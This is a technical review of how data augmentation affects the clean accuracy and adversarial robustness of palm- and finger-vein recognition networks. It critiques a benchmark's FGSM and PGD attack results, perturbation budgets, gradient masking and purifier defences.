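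Each network was trained once without augmentation and once with each of the 30 methods. Every run started from random weights and went through the training images 600 times. Fifteen of the methods alter a single image, for example by rotating it, adding noise or blanking out a region. Ten combine two or more images, and the remaining five change only the labels that the network learns to predict.

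Three of the five datasets, VERA220, TJU600 and SCUT1100, contain palm veins, and the number in each name is its number of palms. The other two, FV-USM and SDUMLA-HMT, contain finger veins from 123 and 106 people. The networks had only four to ten training images of each palm or finger. All the tests are closed-set, so the results don't cover people the networks weren't trained on.

The benchmark has six dimensions: recognition performance, calibration, image corruption, occlusion, adversarial attack and the cost of training.

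### Mixing images and softening labels

MixUp, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in *mixup* (2017), blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

image = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂

label = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂

Here *y* is a list with a 1 for the right person and a 0 for everyone else. Suppose *x*₁ shows Ann's palm, *x*₂ shows Ben's, and λ is 0.7. Each pixel of the new image is 70% Ann's and 30% Ben's, and the network's target output is 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben. The training program picks new pairs and a new λ each time. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues wanted the network's output to change gradually between training examples, which they expected to reduce memorisation and make adversarial attacks harder.

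CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to the area each image covers. If the rectangle comes from Ben's palm and covers 30% of Ann's image, the label is again 0.7 Ann and 0.3 Ben. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) argued that MixUp's blends look unnatural and are ambiguous at every point, whereas each region of a CutMix image still shows one real object.

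A random rectangle can cover the part of an image that identifies someone. PuzzleMix (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) is designed to avoid this. It first measures each region's importance by how strongly the region affects the network's loss. It then chooses a mask that keeps the more important of the two images in each region, and moves pieces of the images so that important regions don't hide each other. The mask also determines the proportions in which the two images' labels are mixed.

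Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but lowers the training target for the correct palm from 1 to about 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other palms. With the 600 palms of TJU600 and the benchmark's setting of 0.1, the targets are 0.90017 for the correct palm and 0.00017 for each of the others. Training therefore no longer pushes the probability of the correct palm ever closer to 1.

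None of these methods changes the finished network's size or speed. Two versions of ResNet18, one trained with MixUp and one with label smoothing, would differ only in their weights, and a buyer could hardly tell them apart by their ordinary test scores.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

Augmentation can raise clean accuracy enormously, especially where the network without it does badly. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

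| Dataset | Body part | No augmentation | MixUp | Most accurate single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA220 | palm | 71.45% | 95.27% | 95.55% (PuzzleMix) |
| TJU600 | palm | 85.55% | 93.90% | 95.25% (PuzzleMix) |
| SCUT1100 | palm | 96.05% | 99.09% | 99.35% (GuidedMixup) |
| FV-USM | finger | 38.52% | 86.75% | 93.90% (RandAugment) |
| SDUMLA-HMT | finger | 84.51% | 79.87% | 98.66% (RICAP) |

Methods that mix images perform best on the palm datasets. GuidedMixup, one such method, uses the important regions of both images. Results are less uniform on the finger datasets. RandAugment, which applies two randomly chosen alterations to each image, performs best on FV-USM. On SDUMLA-HMT, MixUp makes ResNet18 worse, while RICAP, which assembles each training image from pieces of four others, removes about nine-tenths of the model's errors.

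On SDUMLA-HMT, training with rotated images raises ResNet18's accuracy from 84.51% to 91.19%, and training with shifted images raises it to 90.17%. Rotation probably helps because the placement and orientation of the fingers vary in that dataset. These results contradict the researchers' own conclusion that flips, rotations and shifts reduce accuracy on every dataset because they disturb the vein pattern.

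Mixing also improves results on the stricter measures that biometric testers prefer. On SCUT1100, MixUp reduces ResNet18's equal error rate from 0.30% to 0.07%. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the true accept rate rises from 97.30% to 99.63%. The researchers take such results as evidence that high-security systems need advanced mixing methods, but their own attack results make that recommendation hard to accept as it stands.

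### The same networks under attack

The researchers attacked only networks trained on TJU600 and SCUT1100, so there are no attack results for finger veins or for VERA220. They used FGSM and PGD, the two white-box attacks from the previous section, with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.2/255. This is a fifth of one brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. It is also about 19 times smaller than the 0.015 that Qin and colleagues used against general-purpose networks. PGD took ten steps of 0.05/255, which add up to 2.5 times the budget, enough to reach the limit.

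The table below shows ResNet18's results on TJU600. The equal error rate (EER) and true accept rate (TAR) come from unaltered images, and the last two columns give accuracy under attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | EER | TAR at FMR 0.0001 | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.55% | 1.72% | 81.23% | 40.93% | 30.45% |
| TrivialAugment | 89.23% | 1.18% | 87.78% | 53.20% | 42.12% |
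| CutMix | 92.97% | 0.79% | 91.16% | 51.53% | 28.13% |
| MixUp | 93.90% | 0.84% | 92.51% | 18.80% | 4.87% |
| PuzzleMix | 95.25% | 0.46% | 94.45% | 30.75% | 6.70% |
| Label smoothing | 94.88% | 0.84% | 93.71% | 75.18% | 70.37% |

MixUp cuts errors on clean images by more than half compared with no augmentation. But under a PGD attack, the network trained with MixUp classifies 292 of 6,000 images correctly (4.87%), compared with 1,827 for the network trained without augmentation. The attack success rate, measured only on images that each network classified correctly before the attack, is 95% with MixUp and 64% without augmentation.

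The MixUp and label smoothing versions of ResNet18 have the same equal error rate, and their clean accuracies differ by one percentage point. Under PGD attack, one gives 292 correct answers and the other gives 4,222.

The true accept rate does not reveal the problem, even at a strict false match rate. MixUp raises this figure by 11 points to 92.51%, only 1.2 points below label smoothing. Every impostor comparison used to set the threshold is still between two ordinary images.

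Measuring only clean accuracy would also hide the benefit of adding noise to the training images. With added noise, ResNet18's clean accuracy on TJU600 is almost unchanged at 85.17% and its equal error rate worsens to 2.38%, but its accuracy under PGD rises from 30.45% to 49.55%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise barely helped with handwritten digits, but their attack was hundreds of times larger than this one.

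Like Qin and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark counts any wrong identity as a successful attack, so the results don't show how often an attacker could pass as a chosen victim. The researchers also didn't measure error rates under attack at a fixed threshold.

### Seven networks and two datasets

ResNet18 on TJU600 is one of 14 combinations of network and dataset. This table gives accuracy under PGD for all of them.

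| Network | TJU600: no augmentation | TJU600: MixUp | TJU600: label smoothing | SCUT1100: no augmentation | SCUT1100: MixUp | SCUT1100: label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.45% | 4.87% | 70.37% | 89.86% | 85.58% | 96.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.68% | 12.33% | 69.43% | 83.75% | 87.69% | 92.51% |
| FVRASNet | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.14% | 0.02% | 11.73% |
| AMPVNet | 15.93% | 3.45% | 45.73% | 85.27% | 76.25% | 95.49% |
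| StarLKNet-S | 6.73% | 7.22% | 58.73% | 85.76% | 75.66% | 92.27% |
| ViT-S | 0.48% | 5.23% | 6.67% | 46.40% | 72.56% | 61.16% |
| Swin-T | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.73% | 30.36% | 2.80% | 73.18% |

The sharpest reversal between clean and adversarial performance is on SCUT1100. FVRASNet trained with MixUp has a clean accuracy of 97.22%, an equal error rate of 0.25% and a true accept rate of 97.98% at the strict threshold. ResNet18 without augmentation is slightly worse on all three, at 96.05%, 0.30% and 97.30%. Under PGD attack, however, FVRASNet identifies only one of 5,500 images correctly, while ResNet18 identifies more than 4,900.

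FVRASNet scores only 0.14% under PGD even without MixUp, so MixUp didn't cause that collapse. The cause could be the network's design or its training, because the researchers trained FVRASNet and ResNet18 with different optimisers, the procedures that update the weights. Adding noise to FVRASNet's training images raised its PGD accuracy on SCUT1100 to 57.20% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.96% to 85.87%. Of the three versions of FVRASNet, this noise-trained one is the least accurate on clean images and by far the most robust.

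MixUp clearly lowers PGD accuracy in seven of the 14 combinations and clearly raises it in three. MobileNetV2 on SCUT1100 goes from 83.75% to 87.69%, and ViT-S improves on both datasets, by 26 points on SCUT1100. The remaining four are nearly tied, three of them because the network was already failing on almost every image.

CutMix is a bigger problem for the researchers' general conclusion that methods based on mixing are fragile. On SCUT1100, it improves both clean and PGD accuracy for all seven networks. ResNet18's accuracy rises from 96.05% to 98.76% on clean images and from 89.86% to 94.55% under PGD. On TJU600, CutMix still raises ResNet18's clean accuracy, but it lowers ResNet18's PGD accuracy by about two points and MobileNetV2's by 22. So the conclusion fits MixUp and PuzzleMix on TJU600 much better than it fits mixing in general.

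Label smoothing raises accuracy under PGD attack in all 14 combinations. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) also found gains against several attacks on small photographs and digits, but *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that attacks with larger steps and repeated starts can overcome this protection.

Networks with higher clean accuracy tend to be somewhat more robust. Across the 31 versions of ResNet18 on TJU600, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and PGD accuracy is about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On SCUT1100 it is about 0.57. Methods that severely reduce a network's clean accuracy tend to do the same to its robustness, which accounts for part of the correlation.

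The augmentation methods with the highest clean accuracy often make a model less accurate under attack. On SCUT1100, the four methods with the highest clean accuracy for ResNet18 are GuidedMixup, StarMixup (another blending method), PuzzleMix and MixUp, and all four leave it less accurate under PGD than no augmentation does. The method with the best clean accuracy lowers PGD accuracy in ten of the 14 combinations, although in three of the 14, PGD accuracy is below 1% both with that method and without augmentation.

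### Blur, noise and missing regions

Developers often test robustness with blurred or noisy images, which are easy to make. The researchers did this too, applying 19 kinds of corruption to VERA220 and TJU600. They took the corruptions from a benchmark for photographs. Even its mildest level made vein networks fail badly, so they added two milder ones. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on TJU600, averaged over the corruptions.

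| Training method | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 76.99% | 59.31% | 30.01% |
| MixUp | 88.72% | 75.66% | 40.20% |
| PuzzleMix | 89.49% | 73.25% | 37.99% |
| Label smoothing | 89.53% | 72.22% | 40.13% |
| Added noise | 79.48% | 66.68% | 44.38% |
| TrivialAugment | 82.67% | 66.80% | 44.35% |

MixUp is among the methods most resistant to blur and noise. Only three of the 30 beat it at the mildest level, and none beats it at the middle level. But under PGD attacks, only three do worse. A developer who checked clean accuracy, the strict true accept rate, and resistance to blur and noise would have a reason to choose MixUp from each of the three, yet an attacker could fool the resulting network on almost every image.

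These results are compatible because PGD, unlike blur, exploits the network's own weights. MixUp seems to help ResNet18 handle most image changes while leaving or making it very sensitive to a few.

Different methods did best in the occlusion test. The researchers covered square regions of the test images, up to half of the area, and compared ten methods with ResNet18. Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training images, did well, as did CutMix and PuzzleMix. This is unsurprising, since all three train a network to recognise a palm from part of it.

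### Why MixUp might make a network easier to attack

The researchers say that training with mixed labels blurs the boundaries between people and so gives an attacker more gradients to exploit. They didn't test this, for example by measuring how far the images lie from those boundaries, and it fits their own results poorly. Label smoothing also softens labels, yet it has the highest PGD accuracy of all the methods for ResNet18 on TJU600, so soft labels alone can't be the cause. CutMix mixes labels in the same way as MixUp but does far less harm.

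Earlier theory pointed in the opposite direction. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that training with MixUp is approximately the same as ordinary training plus three penalty terms:

MixUp loss ≈ ordinary loss + *R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃.

The penalties depend on how steeply the output changes with the input, and on how much that slope varies. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they proved that the MixUp loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under a small attack, so making the MixUp loss small also makes that approximation small. They extended the argument to some neural networks.

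How small the attack must be depends on the data. In the proof for logistic regression, the covered budget is

ε = *R* · *c* · E[1 − λ].

Here *c* is a lower limit on the typical size of a pixel value, and *R* is the smallest cosine, ignoring its sign, between the model's weights and any training image. With MixUp's setting in the benchmark, the last factor is 1/3, because the proof averages λ over an adjusted distribution. In an invented example where *c* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.01, the proof covers attacks of about 0.4 brightness levels, twice the benchmark's budget. Reducing *R* to 0.001 lowers the coverage to about 0.04 levels, a fifth of the budget. A single training image that is almost perpendicular to the weights can therefore make the guarantee useless. The proof also concerns the loss, so even where it applies, it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

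Zhang, Deng and colleagues expected MixUp to help mainly against single-step attacks, and left iterated attacks such as PGD to future work. The original MixUp experiments by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues fit that expectation. They used photographs and a larger network, ResNet-101, and let the attacks change each pixel value by up to four brightness levels. MixUp raised accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack from 9.3% to 24.8%, but under a ten-step version, accuracy was only 0.4% with MixUp and 0.1% without it.

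ResNet18 behaves similarly on SCUT1100. With MixUp, its accuracy under FGSM is slightly higher than without augmentation (91.73% against 90.38%), but under PGD it is about four points lower. On TJU600, however, MixUp more than halves accuracy even under FGSM, which this theory doesn't predict. PuzzleMix's result there is also surprising, because Kim and colleagues reported that, on photographs, it made networks more robust to attacks than other mixing methods did. Their method also had an option to add adversarially altered images to the training, which the benchmark's listed settings for PuzzleMix don't include.

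The data may be part of the explanation. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) describes a dataset on which a model can almost minimise the MixUp loss and still misclassify the original training examples. It also cites earlier work in which the label of a blended example conflicts with the label of a real example at the same point. Such conflicts might be more common in palm-vein images than in photographs of dogs and lorries, because palm-vein images all show faint dark lines on similar grey tissue. This is speculation, and it does not explain why MixUp does much more damage on one palm dataset than on the other.

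The gap between MixUp and CutMix might also be due to the different settings the researchers used. Both methods draw λ from a beta distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the two images share the result. MixUp had α = 1, which makes all proportions equally likely. CutMix had α = 0.2, which makes lopsided mixtures more likely. About two-thirds of CutMix's mixtures take less than a tenth from one of the two images, compared with a fifth of MixUp's. CutMix might be safer simply because its training images were closer to the originals.

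The results for the other mixing methods partly support this. ResNet18 scores below 15% under PGD on TJU600 when trained with PuzzleMix, GuidedMixup or StarMixup, which used an α of 1 or 2. It scores between 16% and 30% with GridMix, FMix and SaliencyMix, which used α = 0.2. But it scores 22.13% with ResizeMix, which pastes a shrunken image into another and used α = 1, so the kind of mixing may matter too. Training MixUp with α = 0.2 and repeating the attack would be a simple way to find out.

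### The best recipes and the missing attack

Combining methods of different kinds gives the highest accuracy on VERA220. ResNet18 reaches 95.27% with MixUp alone and 97.18% when label smoothing is added. The best combination is PuzzleMix, label smoothing and AutoAugment, which alters single images according to a fixed set of policies. Its accuracy is 98.00%, with a true accept rate of 95.27% at the strict threshold. On TJU600, the same combination has an accuracy of 96.50% and a true accept rate of 96.12%.

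The researchers did not attack any networks trained with these combinations. On TJU600, ResNet18 scores 70.37% under PGD when trained with label smoothing alone and 6.70% with PuzzleMix alone, so a network trained with both could plausibly score almost anywhere between. Testing these combinations under attack would be the most useful addition to the benchmark, because a developer reading it for accuracy would copy them.

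The benchmark's overall ranking also leaves out accuracy under attack. It weighs clean accuracy against training time, memory, computation and extra parameters. A method is in the top group if every method that beats it on one of these measures is worse on another, so it can get there however badly its networks do against PGD. For MobileNetV2 on VERA220, the top group includes MixUp, which raises accuracy from 71.64% to 95.55% and takes 5.04 seconds per pass through the training data instead of 5.02. It also includes PuzzleMix, at 95.91% and 8.66 seconds. Label smoothing, at 75.95%, is in the second group.

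## What a robustness score depends on

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a low score is a more reliable estimate than a high one. ResNet18 trained with MixUp kept 4.87% accuracy under PGD on TJU600, which means its robust accuracy is at most 4.87%. A stronger attack could still greatly reduce the 70.37% measured for label smoothing.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. A model that scores 30% under PGD might drop to 25% under a stronger attack, while one that scores 60% might drop to 2%. Before ranking them, a reader needs to know how large a change the attack could make and how well it searched within that limit.

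### From a fifth of a brightness level to half the scale

Perturbation budgets in palm and vein experiments differ by a factor of more than 600. The smallest is in *AGVBench*. The largest is in *Adversarial attack vulnerability for multi‐biometric authentication system* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2024), which tested attacks on a system that combines fingerprint, palmprint and iris. The table converts the budgets to brightness levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1 in each experiment. It also includes Mądry and colleagues' budget for small photographs, a common choice in research on such images.

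| Experiment | ε | Brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| *AGVBench*, palm veins | 0.2/255 | 0.2 |
| Qin and colleagues, general image networks, Tongji palms | 0.01 and 0.015 | 2.6 and 3.8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, small photographs | 8/255 | 8 |
| Qin and colleagues, smaller networks, Tongji palms | 0.03 and 0.05 | 7.7 and 12.8 |
| Qin and colleagues, Hong Kong palms | 0.2 and 0.3 | 51 and 76.5 |
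| Lee and colleagues, three traits | up to 0.5 | up to 127.5 |

A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. A network that fails at a budget of 0.2 levels therefore also fails at 8, but one that holds up at 0.2 may still fail at 8, which is 40 times larger.

*AGVBench* uses a tiny perturbation budget because vein images have low contrast. But saving the attacked image in the usual 8-bit format undoes the attack, because a pixel changed from 120 to 120.2 is rounded back to 120. To carry out the attack as tested, an attacker would have to pass fractional pixel values directly to the network after the software has loaded the image. Someone with that much access probably has easier ways to gain entry.

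Those fractions probably don't explain the fragility in the benchmark results, though. In the linear model from the section on adversarial perturbation, moving every pixel by a fifth of a level shifts the score by the same amount, on average, as moving a random fifth of the pixels by one full level. For a 224 × 224 image, that is about 10,000 pixels, and an ordinary image file can store the result. An attacker who picked the most influential pixels would need fewer. Real networks aren't linear, but such an attack at ε = 1/255 would very likely do similar damage, and it would be easy to test.

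The researchers also do not say whether the budget applies to raw or normalised pixels. Most image networks receive normalised values, calculated by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. A typical standard deviation for photographs is about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack added 0.2/255 after that step, the original image would change by only 0.045 levels. The networks that failed would then be more fragile than they appear, and the high scores would apply to an even smaller range of attacks.

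### When the attacker can erase the palm

Lee and colleagues combined the three traits both by merging the match scores and by merging the features the networks extract. They then attacked the system with FGSM. At ε = 0.5, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 1.8% when they attacked the palmprint, to 0.3% when they attacked the iris, and to 73.1% when they attacked the fingerprint.

At this budget, an attacker could produce the uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues warned about. FGSM instead shifts each pixel by half the scale, which turns a mid-grey pixel black or white. Anyone looking at the result would notice, so the experiment can't show whether a change people wouldn't notice would fool the system.

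Combining traits did not prevent a wrong decision when the palmprint was bad, even though the other two traits were untouched. This matters to a bank that adds an iris camera in the hope that an attacker will have to fool both sensors.

The researchers interpret the fingerprint result as resilience, but the combined system may simply give fingerprints little weight. A system that ignored fingerprints completely would stay at 99.5% however the attacker altered them. Replacing each trait with a plain grey image and measuring accuracy again would be a useful control. If a grey palmprint also reduced accuracy to about 2%, the attack's careful choice of direction would have added nothing.

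For a digital attack, a sensible range of budgets runs from 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit file can hold, to the point where a person or an automatic quality check would notice the change. Testing several budgets in that range would show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. It would also expose a faulty attack if accuracy ever rose.

### How a model can hide its gradients

FGSM and PGD use a model's gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking makes those gradients less useful, so the attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist and make the model look more robust than it is.

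Suppose a recognition system rounds every pixel to the nearest of 16 shades before its network processes the image. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded shade, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM shifts each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so where the gradient is zero, it doesn't change the image. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy, even though a change that pushes many pixels across a rounding boundary might still fool the network.

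Masking can also come from arithmetic. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the score *a*ᵢ is

∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for person *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Multiply all the scores of a trained model by 1,000. The ranking stays the same, so every answer does too. But a lead of 0.2 for the right person becomes a lead of 200, and a computer using 32-bit numbers stores the other probabilities as exactly zero. Every *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ is then zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. The model is exactly as easy to fool as before, and an attacker can undo the trick by dividing the scores by 1,000.

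Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out the main causes of masking in 2018. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, summarise these causes and the remedy for each:

- A step such as rounding breaks the gradient. The attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA.
- The defence changes the image at random, so the gradient points somewhere different each time. The attacker averages over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
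- The gradient becomes too small or too large to use. The attacker rewrites the calculation to keep the numbers in a workable range.

Naseer and colleagues add a case that fits none of these. The gradient exists and is stable, but the shape of the loss around each image keeps the attack from finding an adversarial example.

### Warning signs and stronger attacks

An attack may not be working properly if PGD does clearly less damage than FGSM, or if an attacker with the model's weights does no better than one without them. The same is true if more steps or a larger budget makes the model more accurate.

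The palm-vein results of Qin and colleagues fail the first of these checks in a consistent pattern. On the Tongji images, PGD was weaker than FGSM in all ten comparisons on the five smaller networks, and stronger in all six on the three general image networks. The most extreme case at ε = 0.03 was FV-CNN, which had 14.9% accuracy under FGSM and 78.6% under PGD.

PGD steps that were too few or too small could explain this pattern. The smaller networks faced the larger budgets, and the same steps could reach a limit of 0.015 but stop short of 0.05. Masking in the smaller networks could also produce the pattern. The published settings don't include the number or size of the steps.

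A robustness score also depends on how the results are summarized. The eight networks averaged 60.5% accuracy across both attacks and both budgets. Taking the lower of the two results at each network's larger budget gives an average of 42.9%. The second figure is closer to what robust accuracy is meant to measure, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

Croce and Hein built that idea into AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly recognised only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it. The tester has almost nothing to tune. This removes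 a common source of error, since people often test defences they invented themselves and have little reason to keep improving the attack.

AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, which can work poorly against a particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed to break a specific defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, although the inventors of those defences had tried to test them the same way. Naseer and colleagues found that several recent defences generally passed the simple checks but still lost much of their accuracy under a stronger attack.

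Better tests are now fairly easy to run. SecML-Torch, a robustness-testing toolkit, lets users change an attack's loss or optimiser, average over the randomness in a defence and find the worst result for each image across several attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, depends on AutoAttack, according to an installation note on the Python package index PyPI. *AGVBench* used only FGSM and ten-step PGD in July 2026, six years after AutoAttack appeared.

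### Is label smoothing a real defence?

Label smoothing had the best results under attack for several networks in the vein benchmark, but researchers who work on photographs have good reason to distrust such results.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* compares a label-smoothed network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The smoothed network's training included no attacked images. Without smoothing, the same kind of network scored 0% under PGD.

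| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| One of AutoAttack's PGD versions | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong answer on each restart, while ODI starts from points where the model's outputs differ widely. Label smoothing appears to beat adversarial training by more than 23 points under twenty-step PGD. Under ODI, the network trained with label smoothing gets almost everything wrong, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy barely changes.

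Two results suggested that the smoothed network was less robust than it seemed, even before anyone ran the stronger attacks. PGD reduced its accuracy more with ten large steps than with twenty or forty smaller ones. The network also failed on images that the researchers had made by attacking an ordinary network, although attackers usually do better with access to the target.

Some algebra shows what smoothing does to the scores. Let *M*ᵢ be the margin between the score for the right answer and the score for wrong answer *i*. With *K* possible answers and a smoothing factor α, the training loss is

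log(1 + Σ exp(−*M*ᵢ)) + (α/*K*) Σ *M*ᵢ.

The first term falls as the margins grow, and ordinary training uses only this term, so it keeps pushing them up. The second term rises with the margins and puts a stop to this. If all the margins are equal, the loss is lowest at

*M* = ln(*K*/α − *K* + 1).

For ten classes, that is 4.5 with α = 0.1 and only 0.75 with α = 0.9, the value behind the table above.

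Smaller margins don't by themselves make a model harder or easier to fool. If the scores change roughly linearly around an image, an attack succeeds once

ε · ‖∇*z*(right) − ∇*z*(wrong)‖₁ ≥ *M*,

where *z* is a score and the double bars add up the absolute values over all pixels. Goibert argued that smoothing protects a model by reducing the difference between the two gradients, so that the attacker needs a larger ε. But smoothing also shrinks *M*. If it merely divided every score by ten, both sides would be ten times smaller and the same ε would work.

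Weak gradients can't fully explain PGD's failure either, because PGD uses only their signs. More likely, the gradient near the original image leads to places where the model's answer doesn't change. Longer steps and new starting points would help an attack escape such places, and those are the changes that broke the smoothed network.

Naseer and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 images that were attacked in a single step from a random starting point. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD was about 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with a smoothing factor of 0.75. When they trained on ten-step attacks, the masking largely went away, so smoothing doesn't always cause it. Their own attack avoids the problem by using a second model whose gradients aren't masked. It pushes the target's outputs in the direction that would fool the second model.

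It is less clear how much of this applies to veins. The vein benchmark used α = 0.1, and on CIFAR-10, smoothing gave marked protection against PGD only when α was above about 0.3. With 600 palms and α = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 8.6, so the palm networks' scores are much less compressed than those in the table. PGD also did more damage than FGSM to the label-smoothed version of every vein network on both datasets, as expected. Over a change of only a fifth of a brightness level, the loss curves little, so a simple attack may come close to the worst case.

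These points make it plausible that part of the benefit is real at the benchmark's budget, but they give little reason to expect it to last at 1/255, let alone 8/255.

The obvious next test is to run AutoAttack, with restarts, on the label-smoothed ResNet18 at budgets of 0.2, 1 and 4 brightness levels. Further checks could use images made by attacking the version without smoothing, and images from Yang and colleagues' trained generator. If any of these attacks reduced accuracy below 70.37% at the original budget, the benchmark would have overestimated the network's robustness.

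### Cleaning the image before recognition

Another way to defend a vein system is to put a second network, called a purifier, in front of the unchanged recognition network. The purifier rebuilds each incoming image, ideally keeping the veins and removing the attacker's changes.

In 2023, Li, Ruan and colleagues proposed VeinGuard, the first purifier for palm veins. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make realistic images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. VeinGuard puts a trainable network in front of a generator that has already learned to produce vein images, and together they learn to reproduce the original image as closely as possible. Because the generator has learned what veins look like, it should reproduce an attacker's perturbation poorly.

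Qin and colleagues argue that networks of this type can become too good at copying and reproduce the perturbation along with the veins. Their own purifier, MsMemoryGAN, limits what the network can draw:

1. Two encoders turn the image into features, one at a quarter of its original resolution and the other at an eighth.
2. At each scale, a small network compares the features with 1,000 stored patterns and gives every pattern a weight. The weights add up to one.
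3. The purifier sets weights below a threshold of about 1/1,000 to zero and rescales the rest.
4. It replaces the features with the weighted sum of the remaining patterns, **ẑ** = Σ *w*ᵢ**m**ᵢ.
5. Decoders build a new image from these sums, and the recognition network sees only that image.

The purifier learns its patterns only from clean images. Training rewards it for matching the original image's pixels and the features that a standard image network extracts from that image, for using few patterns, and for producing patches that a discriminator classifies as real. In the example from the section on adversarial perturbation, purification restored the network's confidence in the right person to 98.5%.

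The table gives average accuracy over eight recognition networks. DiffPure, another purifier in the comparison, adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it.

| Palms and attack | Clean | Attacked | VeinGuard | DiffPure | MsMemoryGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongji, FGSM and PGD | 97.9% | 60.5% | 76.9% | 66.7% | 92.7% |
| Tongji, SPSA | 97.9% | 64.7% | 79.0% | 65.9% | 91.2% |
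| Hong Kong, FGSM and PGD | 95.6% | 38.9% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| Hong Kong, SPSA | 95.6% | 38.0% | 70.2% | 87.2% | 91.2% |

These are large gains, but the attacker in the experiments doesn't know about the purifier. The researchers chose δ to raise the loss of the recognition network *f* on *x* + δ, then measured the accuracy of *f*(*g*(*x* + δ)), where *g* is the purifier. An adaptive attacker would instead choose δ to raise the loss of *f*(*g*(*x* + δ)).

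That attack looks straightforward because the purifier consists mostly of ordinary network layers, so backpropagation can carry the gradient through *g* as well as *f*. The step that sets small weights to zero blocks part of the gradient, but BPDA is designed to handle such steps. Even the SPSA results understate the threat, because the researchers sent the attack's queries to the recognition network alone. An attacker querying a real terminal would see the combined output of the purifier and the recognition network.

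With MsMemoryGAN in place, PV-CNN scored 91.1% under FGSM at ε = 0.03 and 95.3% at ε = 0.05. Worst-case accuracy can't rise as ε increases, so at 0.05 it is at most 91.1%, at least 4.2 points below the FGSM score.

Purification can also lower accuracy. PV-CNN recognised 89.9% of the images attacked with PGD at ε = 0.03, but only 85.4% after VeinGuard processed them. The results don't include accuracy on purified clean images, which a bank would need to know because nearly all of its customers' images will be clean.

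MsMemoryGAN might still withstand an adaptive attack, and its limited set of patterns might make the attacker's job harder, but similar defences have a poor record. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented several defences, including PixelDefend, an earlier purifier for photographs. The 92.7% is MsMemoryGAN's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know that it is there. Measuring its accuracy against one who does would require attacking MsMemoryGAN and the recognition network together.

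## Whether accuracy and robustness must trade off

People often conflate three claims about accuracy and robustness. The weakest is that a model's clean accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. A stronger claim is that methods that raise one often lower the other. The strongest is that no model can be both accurate and robust. A bank would have to choose permanently between recognising its customers and resisting attackers only if this last claim were true.

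There is good evidence that higher accuracy does not guarantee greater robustness. In the vein benchmark, more accurate versions of ResNet18 tended to be only somewhat more robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found the opposite relation in 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate networks. According to the paper's fitted curve, the change needed to fool a network is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

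The claim about methods tends to be true but has exceptions. For ResNet18 on palm veins, TrivialAugment and label smoothing raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, although a better attack might shrink the second gain. A network that can still improve on both measures hasn't reached a point where they must trade off, so results like these don't show whether such a point exists.

### A dataset where the trade-off is unavoidable

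*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on one artificial dataset. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak, each mostly noise with an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

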